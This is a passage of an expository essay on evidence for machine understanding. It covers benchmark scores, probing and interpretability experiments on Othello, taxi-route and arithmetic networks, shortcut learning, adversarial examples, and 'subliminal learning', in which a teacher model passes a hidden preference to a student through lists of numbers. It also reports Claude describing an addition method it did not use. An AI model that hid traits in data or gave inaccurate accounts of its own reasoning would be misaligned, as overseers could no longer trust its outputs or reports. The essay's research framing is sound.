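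OpenAI had already complained about the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where Bigio and Sanders explain that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol had to work out the game afresh at each turn from brief notes and a partial record of its moves, which would handicap a person too. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible and the later results for Astra fit it.

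Sol's score of 7.8 per cent partly reflected its memory settings. Reading it as a measure of how well Sol can learn an unfamiliar game is the reverse of mistaking a shortcut for understanding, and just as easy a mistake to make. ARC Prize still has a reason to keep the Standard harness, since it lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also thinks that a truly general system should be able to cope with that harness. The adapter's score is a better guide to what Astra can work out, while the standard score shows how much Astra depends on the support it gets.

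Scores have also risen in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems (13 per cent) in one run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's later post *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now claims 98 per cent, which leaves almost no room for the test to measure further improvement. Epoch AI replaced the original problem set in the meantime, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

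OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which raises the suspicion of leaked answers. Epoch AI checked this for GPT-5.4 Pro and found that it solved 55 per cent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI hadn't seen and only 25 per cent of those it had. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a leak would be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI had seen. That check doesn't cover Astra.

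These results limit what can be shown by arguments from failure, which say that a system that understood the subject would pass a certain test, that the model fails it, and that it therefore doesn't understand. At best, such an argument tells us about the model that took the test. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that models of the GPT-5 period would never solve more than 70 per cent of the problems, however many times they were run. That may well have been right about those models, and the title limits the claim to "today's models". Sceptics have often been less careful, and have treated what one model couldn't do as something no language model could ever do. They can no longer use low scores on ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath that way.

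However, better scores can't refute the findings about potemkins and unintended rules. Mancoridis and colleagues claimed that a good score may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person. Refuting that claim would require running their kind of test on the newer models, preferably alongside people.

Some high scores are harder to explain without understanding than others, though. FrontierMath's grader checks only the final answer, so a model could sometimes reach it by incomplete reasoning. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who misunderstands how a game works wastes moves. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who finished the level. It also kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. I find it hard to see how a model could do this in unfamiliar games without getting at least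 some of their rules right. ARC Prize nonetheless declines to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The models also receive each frame as text, so the scores don't show whether they have overcome the trouble with pictures that Beger and colleagues found.

People also make mistakes on these tests. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but that doesn't mean every person can solve all of them. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public set. People got 27 per cent of the ConceptARC grids wrong, but nobody concludes that they don't understand "inside" and "outside". We attribute their mistakes to haste or boredom because we already believe they have the concepts. If we excuse people this way, we need a reason not to excuse a model that fails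 at the same rate.

The best reason to think a model reads a task differently from people would be a difference in the pattern of mistakes. To find one, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions in the same format, with the same chance to take notes. For the doctor's model, that would mean giving the altered cases to other doctors too. If they miss a normal blood pressure reading in the notes as often as the model does, the case is just hard. If they nearly always catch it and the model still diagnoses preeclampsia, the model was probably relying on something else.

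## What is found inside the networks

Researchers can record every number inside a neural network while it works, change any of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a doctor's brain. This helps them choose between explanations that fit the same answers, such as whether a model diagnosed preeclampsia by representing the disease internally or by linking the wording of the notes directly to a familiar phrase. But the numbers aren't labelled, so researchers have to show what each pattern represents.

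### Reading a state and changing it

Engineers often call any pattern of numbers that varies with the input a "representation". Millière and Buckner describe a stricter use, in which the pattern must carry information about the thing it represents and the network must use that information. Their example is grammar. A model that completes "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will get this wrong.

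To test whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, researchers run it on many sentences whose subjects they have already labeled and record the numbers in one of its layers. They then train a probe, a simple classifier given only those numbers, to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. If the probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the numbers contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

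This shows less than it seems to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the point with a short piece of mathematics. Let S be the sentence, T the property of interest and R the network's numbers. The network computes R from S alone, so R can't contain more information about T than S does:

I(R; T) ≤ I(S; T)

If different sentences always produce different states in the network, each state carries as much information as the sentence that produced it. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out from the state whether the subject is singular or plural, just as it could from the sentence itself, and its success might show only that the probe had learned some grammar.

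The second condition is harder to meet by accident. To test it, researchers erase the information about grammatical number, leave the rest of the state as intact as they can, and check whether the model still makes verbs agree with their subjects. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, and the model got worse at agreement. If the model had not been using that information, erasing it would have made no difference.

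A similar intervention can identify a misrepresentation. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads the subject as "plural", the researchers shift the numbers in the model's state until the probe reads "singular", then run the model again. If the verb is now singular, the mistake probably arose because the model misrepresented the subject. If the probe read "singular" from the start, the model went wrong at some other point.

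Philosophers disagree about whether a state must be able to be wrong to count as a representation. Harding says it must, because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures just as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. That seems right at least about explanation, since a network can have a correct map and still choose a wrong route.

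### A board that nobody described

Grammar is a property of the text itself. To find out whether a network can also model what a text is about, researchers needed a subject simple enough to check. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues chose Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any discs they trap between two of their own. Their network, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves, with no description of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025). Li's group trained it on about 140,000 real games and, separately, on millions that a program had generated from the rules.

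They then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the network's internal state whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights. This is some evidence against the worry that the probes were working out the position themselves, because they had the same chance to do so with the untrained network.

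Li's group also changed the network's numbers so that the probes read a disc as having the other colour. The network's predicted moves then shifted to ones that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which the network could not have memorised.

The original probes were small neural networks themselves. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the network's internal values, did hardly better than chance. These probes had been trained to read each disc as black or white, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that Othello-GPT encodes a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. When they trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", the error rate fell below 10 per cent. The network's encoding is sensible because the same rules for a legal move then apply to both players. A failed probe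 may therefore mean only that the researchers chose different categories from the ones the network uses.

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment on seven models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the generated games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3 to 6 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear transformation to align one model's internal states with another's. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, and a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument that form alone can't teach meaning.

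The alignment result seems weaker than the earlier evidence. The models in that comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and on generated games they still chose illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time. Two networks can learn the same regularities from the same game records, and make the same mistakes, without either having a correct model of the board. Changing a disc in a network's internal board and watching its moves change gives more direct evidence. Othello is also an easy case for people who think form is enough, because a list of moves fixes the whole position, whereas no text contains everything there is to know about a coconut. But the experiments count against the claim that a network trained only to predict tokens can model only how tokens follow one another.

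On a more deflationary reading, the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each cover a few situations. One rule might treat a particular disc as flipped whenever someone has just played next to it and the square beyond it is full. Probes can't easily distinguish such a collection from a general procedure, because they show the network's result but not how it was computed. Testing the network on unusual games can distinguish them, since rules that fit common positions will eventually fail on unusual ones.

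In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether two versions of Othello-GPT allowed the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same position. The version trained on generated games did well, while the one trained on championship games usually failed, although the two had scored about equally on older tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the first version still played nearly perfect games and the second failed immediately. Championship players probably reach a narrower range of positions, so a network can predict their moves with rules that don't work in other positions.

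### The taxi network's map

Vafa and colleagues turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions, each beginning with an origin and a destination, and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network was trained on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes under varying traffic, and one on random routes. The training data did not include a map. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of the origin and destination pairs that were not in its training data, and nearly all its turns were legal.

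Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has a map. For example, in a simple game, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is hardly ever full. To find out whether a program tracks the board, a tester has to look far enough ahead that different positions allow different moves.

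The researchers took pairs of partial routes that had reached the same intersection and were headed for the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. A perfect score is 1. The network trained on random wanderings scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. The researchers also reconstructed the street plan implied by the routes from the network trained on random wanderings. Some streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors in the routes could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstructed plan looked much more like Manhattan.

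Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a forced turn | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Random wanderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the network trained on random wanderings and found an accurate map inside it. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal numbers over many moments when the taxi was there. They could then tell where the taxi was by checking which average the current numbers most resembled. This worked at least nine times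 out of ten for 99.6 per cent of the intersections.

The researchers also "teleported" the taxi when it was one turn from its destination. They subtracted the pattern for its actual position and added the pattern for a nearby intersection from which it would need a different turn. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network's next move was correct for the new position. It never made that move without the edit, and made it only 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections. They also found a separate "goal compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

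The network produced a bad map despite having a good one internally because it has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their patterns overlap. When a long journey is still far from its destination, which was rare in training, the signal for the current position becomes weak. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become stronger, and the network may output a turn that would be legal at that intersection. This often does no harm, because intersections with overlapping patterns tend to allow the same turns.

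Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of long journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, removing about two-thirds of the failures. With detours, success rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, removing about a quarter of the failures. Losing its place explains some of the network's trouble with detours, but either something else also goes wrong or the correction was too crude.

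Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong about this network's map, although they were right that its driving was fragile. Their conclusion holds up better for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position inside those networks at only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. One of the two had this poor map even though it found the shortest route on 97 per cent of ordinary journeys. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where the network trained on more varied games represented the board more reliably.

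In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and others asked a similar question about physics. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets, which should have been easy if it had been using gravity to work out the orbits. But the forces it predicted were inaccurate, and the law that best described them looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

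The network had presumably found a way to predict orbits that doesn't involve forces. Kepler also described the planets' paths without Newton's law of gravity, which came decades later and covered falling objects too. On the unification view, the network understands orbits less well than someone who can explain them with Newton's law, even if both predict them equally well. The evidence that the network doesn't use forces is still tentative, because the test infers what is inside the network from its behaviour after further training, and inferring from behaviour led to the wrong conclusion about the wandering taxi network.

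### How networks add

The clearest examples of networks finding a general rule come from arithmetic. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small network trained on modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock. At first the network seemed only to memorise its examples, but after a researcher left it training over a holiday, it could solve problems it had never seen. The network had also become simpler internally, because a compact procedure had replaced the stored examples.

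Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure in 2023. The real network used a larger number, but the procedure is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The network represents each number as an angle, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. Adding them gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The reset after 12 happens automatically because a full turn returns to the same angle.

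The network then has to turn the angle back into a number. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c matches the sum:

score(c) = cos(30° × (8 + 7 − c))

The correct answer, 3, scores 1.00. But 2 and 4 each score 0.87, which is close enough for a little noise to cause a mistake. The network solves this by doing the sum on several circles that turn at different speeds. Suppose a second circle turns five times as fast, at 150 degrees per hour. On that circle 2 and 4 score badly, while 8 and 10 score well. The two circles agree fully only on the correct answer:

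| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

All the other answers score zero or less.

General-purpose models use circles too. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. The model also has a circle with 12 positions for months, which would make the last step unnecessary, but it doesn't use that circle here. Its adding circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle with period 5, 14 has the same position as 4, 9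 and 19, but the circle with period 20 separates them.

This is good evidence of understanding on the unification view, because one procedure covers questions that look quite different. Other findings about the same family of models are less clear. In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues attributed Llama-3's arithmetic to a bag of heuristics, each of which responds only to a limited range of numbers. The two findings may be compatible, because a general procedure can have parts that each handle only a few cases.

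### Tracing a diagnosis and a sum

In larger models, researchers can trace how the model reached a particular answer. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations with units that are easier to interpret. Only a few of these units, called features, are active at any moment, and each tends to stand for one recognisable concept. The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones. This produced a graph with millions of links, which they pruned to those that contributed most to the answer.

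One of the traced prompts described a 32-year-old pregnant woman with pain, headache and high blood pressure. Queloz and Beckmann report that it asked which one further symptom to ask about, without naming any disease. Claude's first choice was visual disturbances and its second was protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia. The links from the symptoms in the prompt to "visual disturbances" ran through features for preeclampsia. They would have run directly if the model had relied only on which words tend to occur together. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active, as a rival diagnosis.

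When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's first choice of question changed to one about decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis. A doctor who had ruled out preeclampsia might ask the same question. This result is more informative than a wrong or garbled answer would have been, because damage to almost any part of a model can spoil its output.

The result makes it unlikely that the model went directly from the wording of the question to the wording of the answer in this case. It doesn't show that the model understands how preeclampsia affects a patient's eyesight. A student who had memorised a list of diseases and their symptoms could also identify the disease from some symptoms and then name others. To find out whether the model has more than such a list, researchers would need to look for features that represent the causal steps between the disease and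 its symptoms.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at around 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the two paths together give the exact answer, 95, as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

When asked how it got 95, however, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The traced computation was different. This is probably because a model can learn to explain addition from the many explanations people have written, and learn to add separately, without training that connects the two.

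This weakens the case for questioning a model in the way Turing suggested. If the doctor asks why the answer is preeclampsia rather than gallstones, a good reply is evidence that the model can explain the difference. She can check and use that reasoning, but she can't assume it produced the diagnosis. If a shortcut did, the explanation may hide it. Queloz and Beckmann cite Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people, too, misjudge their understanding, feeling sure they know how everyday mechanisms work until someone asks them to explain one. Still, they argue that people who can explain a task can usually do it, and vice versa, which makes a person's explanation better evidence than a model's.

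### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort findings like these into three tiers. The lowest is conceptual understanding, where a network has one feature for the many ways a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.

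The second tier, understanding the state of the world, includes links between features that record facts, such as the link between Michael Jordan and basketball, and internal states that track changes, such as a model's representation of the Othello board. The top tier is principled understanding, where a compact circuit replaces many separate facts, as the clock procedure did. Beckmann and Queloz don't place a whole model in one tier, because the same model can recall one answer from memory, reach another by a crude rule and compute a third.

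The tiers rest on the assumption that understanding consists in grasping connections. Searle would have wanted more, but someone who already accepts an account based on abilities or internal models can use the tiers to decide what to look for.

To explain how such different mechanisms produce one answer, Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury made up of successive panels. Each morning a new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left, adds its own and goes home. Some jurors have relevant expertise, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides or sees the whole case, but the jury has to give a single verdict on the last day. The panels correspond to the model's layers, and the notes to the numbers that layers pass on.

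There is a good deal of evidence that a network can use several mechanisms for the same task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin. In GPT-2, when researchers disable a component that copies the right name into a sentence, components in later layers take over its function. Unreliable mechanisms can also override reliable ones. Researchers found a circuit that correctly identifies whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms often outweigh it when the premises are implausible. On a task about balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

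Competition of this kind can make a model's performance differ from its competence. GPT-4o's failed rhyme, which Mancoridis and colleagues took as a sign of potemkin understanding, could have occurred because a sound grasp of rhyme had too little influence on the words the model wrote. Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when the case correctly activates sound mechanisms and those mechanisms control the output. They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold, meaning how reliably that understanding governs what the model does.

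This explanation could become an excuse for any failure, since a defender can always suppose that the model contains the right mechanism but other mechanisms overrode it. Researchers can test this, though. For the brackets and the taxi network, they found the mechanism, strengthened it and saw performance improve. Nobody should give a model credit for a hidden procedure that no one has found. For someone relying on the answer, understanding that has too little influence on the output may be little better than none.

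### How far inspection can go

The graphs that researchers draw are approximations. The second network doesn't reproduce everything the first one does. Whatever it misses goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret, and pruning the graph removes more. Researchers also group related features under one label, so "the preeclampsia feature" is several features. A successful intervention shows that the group matters, but the graph may still leave out something important.

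Each graph also covers a single prompt. The preeclampsia result shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled one textbook case, and the model might take a shortcut with a patient whose symptoms were less typical or whose notes were worded differently. The addition circuit supports a broader conclusion because researchers found it in several kinds of question. They would still have to check whether it controls the answer when the numbers are larger or the question appears within a long document.

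Having several circuits for one task also makes it harder to prove that a model understands. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes twenty searches of GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a task with everything else switched off. The searches found several such sets, with little overlap. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that if a known circuit is idle, the model may still be using another sound one. But if many small parts of a network can do a task in isolation, finding one of them is weak evidence that the intact network relies on it.

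Othello and Manhattan were also unusually easy to study, because the researchers knew the true position at every step and could train their probes on it. For many illnesses, nobody has a complete account to compare with a model's internal states. Most of the evidence also comes from small or older models. Queloz and Beckmann reply that larger models should be able to learn what small ones can. That is a reasonable claim about what is possible, but it doesn't establish which mechanism a particular large model uses for a particular diagnosis. They note that companies increasingly publish some evidence of this kind when releasing a model, though each company chooses which mechanisms to look for and report.

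People who agree about what is inside a network may still disagree about whether it understands. The wandering taxi network has a map, uses it and can be wrong about its own position, so it meets much of Freeborn's standard for understanding Manhattan's streets. A reader persuaded by *Beyond World Models* would still ask for more. The orbit network shows what might be missing, since it predicted where planets would go without anything like the law that explains why. A probe could help establish whether a network contains such a law, but not whether a system needs one to understand orbits.

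## Experiments on cues that machines use and people do not

The network that predicted orbits without anything like Newton's law at least used the positions of planets. Other machines have reached right answers using cues that no person would count as part of the subject, such as the copyright tag on a photograph. People can see some of these cues once someone points them out, but cannot see others even then.

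### Why asthma seemed to protect people

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die.

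Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The project's doctors thought that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble earlier and get help sooner, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. So the records and the hospital's decision concerned different quantities:

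- in the records: P(death | asthma, usual care)
- for the decision: P(death | asthma, sent home)

More records of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because they would have come from hospitals that gave asthmatics the same special care. On the causal account of understanding, the model did not grasp what would happen if the care were different.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than its other models. On one set of patients, when a patient who had died was compared with one who had survived, the network gave the higher risk to the one who had died 86 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. For instance, pregnant women with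 pneumonia might also get especially aggressive care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the asthma rule, but do not report finding it inside the networks. The inference is reasonable, since a newer kind of readable model learned the same pattern from the records of 14,199 patients. That model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

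Caruana (2022) later pointed out in a talk that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, because they want to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and the model predicts that correctly. The mismatch arises only when a doctor uses its output to decide whom to admit.

### The horse and the copyright tag

Around 1900 a horse called Hans became famous for seeming to understand questions and count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face. Researchers now call a machine that relies on this kind of shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor.

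Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an image classifier that used source tags as a cue for horses. They used a method that divides the classifier's score for a picture among the pixels. For some horse pictures, most of the score came from the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. Cutting out the tag made the evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

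This problem did not show up in the test scores, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and the tag was just as useful in the test. The classifier scored 80.45 on horses, while a neural network that relied on the horse and rider scored 81.60. The neural network, however, recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. These strips were usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

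*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predicts that such classifiers "will certainly fail" in the real world, but neither team measured this. The failure might be less dramatic, because Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their classifier also used horses with riders, and wooden hurdles. If recognizing every tagged horse depended on its tag, removing the tags would make the classifier miss at most about another fifth of the horses. It might miss many more if people gave it pictures of horses in a field with no riders or hurdles.

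### A cat with an elephant's skin

Tags and hurdles are separate from the horse, but a machine can also rely on a different feature of the object itself than people do. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and image-recognition networks then classified each picture into one of 16 categories. The table shows how often each group classified by shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

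| Viewer | Chose the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The experimenters told people that there was no right or wrong answer, so "elephant" is a different reading of the picture rather than a mistake. On ordinary photographs the two readings agree, because things with elephant skin are usually shaped like elephants.

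The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and texture was nearly enough to do well on it. A network that could look only at patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show most shapes, had the right label out of a thousand among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless. After training on these, the same ResNet-50 design chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the original training pictures, not from an inability to use shape.

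### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a machine's answer. An altered picture of a dog may look exactly like the original to a person, but a network that labeled the original correctly now labels it "cat".

It helps to start with a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, it answers "cat". When someone changes each number xᵢ by a small amount δᵢ, the total changes by

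w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker raises each number by 1 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 1 where the weight is negative. Nobody would notice changes this small, but each one raises the total by 0.01, and together they raise it by about 1,505. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 4.

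A deep network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it often behaves roughly like one when the changes to its input are very small. An attacker can work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel using the same calculation that training uses to improve the weights, then adjust the picture instead of the weights.

This explains how tiny changes can add up, but not why the network gives weight to patterns that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that these patterns help to predict the right label. They called them non-robust features because a small change can reverse them.

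In the main experiment, the researchers started with a network trained in the normal way. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until the network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". To a person, it was still a picture of a dog, now with the wrong label. They built a whole training set of such pictures and trained a new network on it. When they tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels, they found that it had still learned to classify them.

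*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this training set. In one, the wrong labels were random, so what people could see in a picture gave no clue to its label. In the other, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule; for example, every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible animals in that version would call ordinary dogs cats. To classify ordinary pictures correctly, a network would have to learn from the invisible patterns, and those patterns would also have to occur in real pictures of cats and dogs.

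The altered picture still shows a dog, so the answer "cat" is false, even if the network has detected a pattern that people can't see and that is usually reliable. The pattern may also have little to do with cats. The test pictures came from the same source as the originals, so either a pattern in fur or a pattern in how people took or stored the photographs could pass the test, just as the copyright tag would have.

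The account is also incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit useful patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws in the network's boundary between categories. The older view that the machine has just made a mistake seems right for adversarial bugs.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pick up a preference from text with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and then ask it to continue lists such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student, initially a copy of the same model without the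 instruction, on the remaining lists. The student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal numbers in a particular direction, and that training on the lists shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. The shift makes both the teacher's lists and the animal's name more probable, so the student can pick up the preference without decoding a message. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the effect. For four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), no such direction could change the model's stated favourite, and preferences for them did not pass to the student.

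Researchers have disagreed about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computation by restricting how the weights can change. They found no transfer when training could change all the weights freely. Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast with about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat 3 per cent of the time after unrestricted training and 87 per cent after the most restricted kind. But with 500,000 lists, unrestricted training also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times was much less effective than adding new lists. LoRA therefore makes the effect much easier to produce but isn't necessary for it.

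Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend on apparently trivial wording. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training ("You are Qwen…"), and in 13 per cent when the researchers left it out. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

Cloud and colleagues had concluded that teacher and student must share a starting model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports weak exceptions. In small models from the Pythia family, 97 per cent of students trained by a copy of themselves developed a stronger preference for the animal than any control student. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order,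 only 19 per cent of students beat every control, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by less than one percentage point.

The signal is sometimes crude. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched them only in how often each number came first in a list. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A statistician could notice that a teacher uses some numbers unusually often, but could not tell from the list that this is connected to owls.

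Unlike the invisible patterns in pictures, which help to sort ordinary photographs, the numbers carry information about the teacher and relate to owls only through the way a particular model links the two. The effect isn't confined to favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher with extra training in counting letters, whose answers to ordinary, unrelated requests made a student better at counting letters too.

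### Training machines on human judgements

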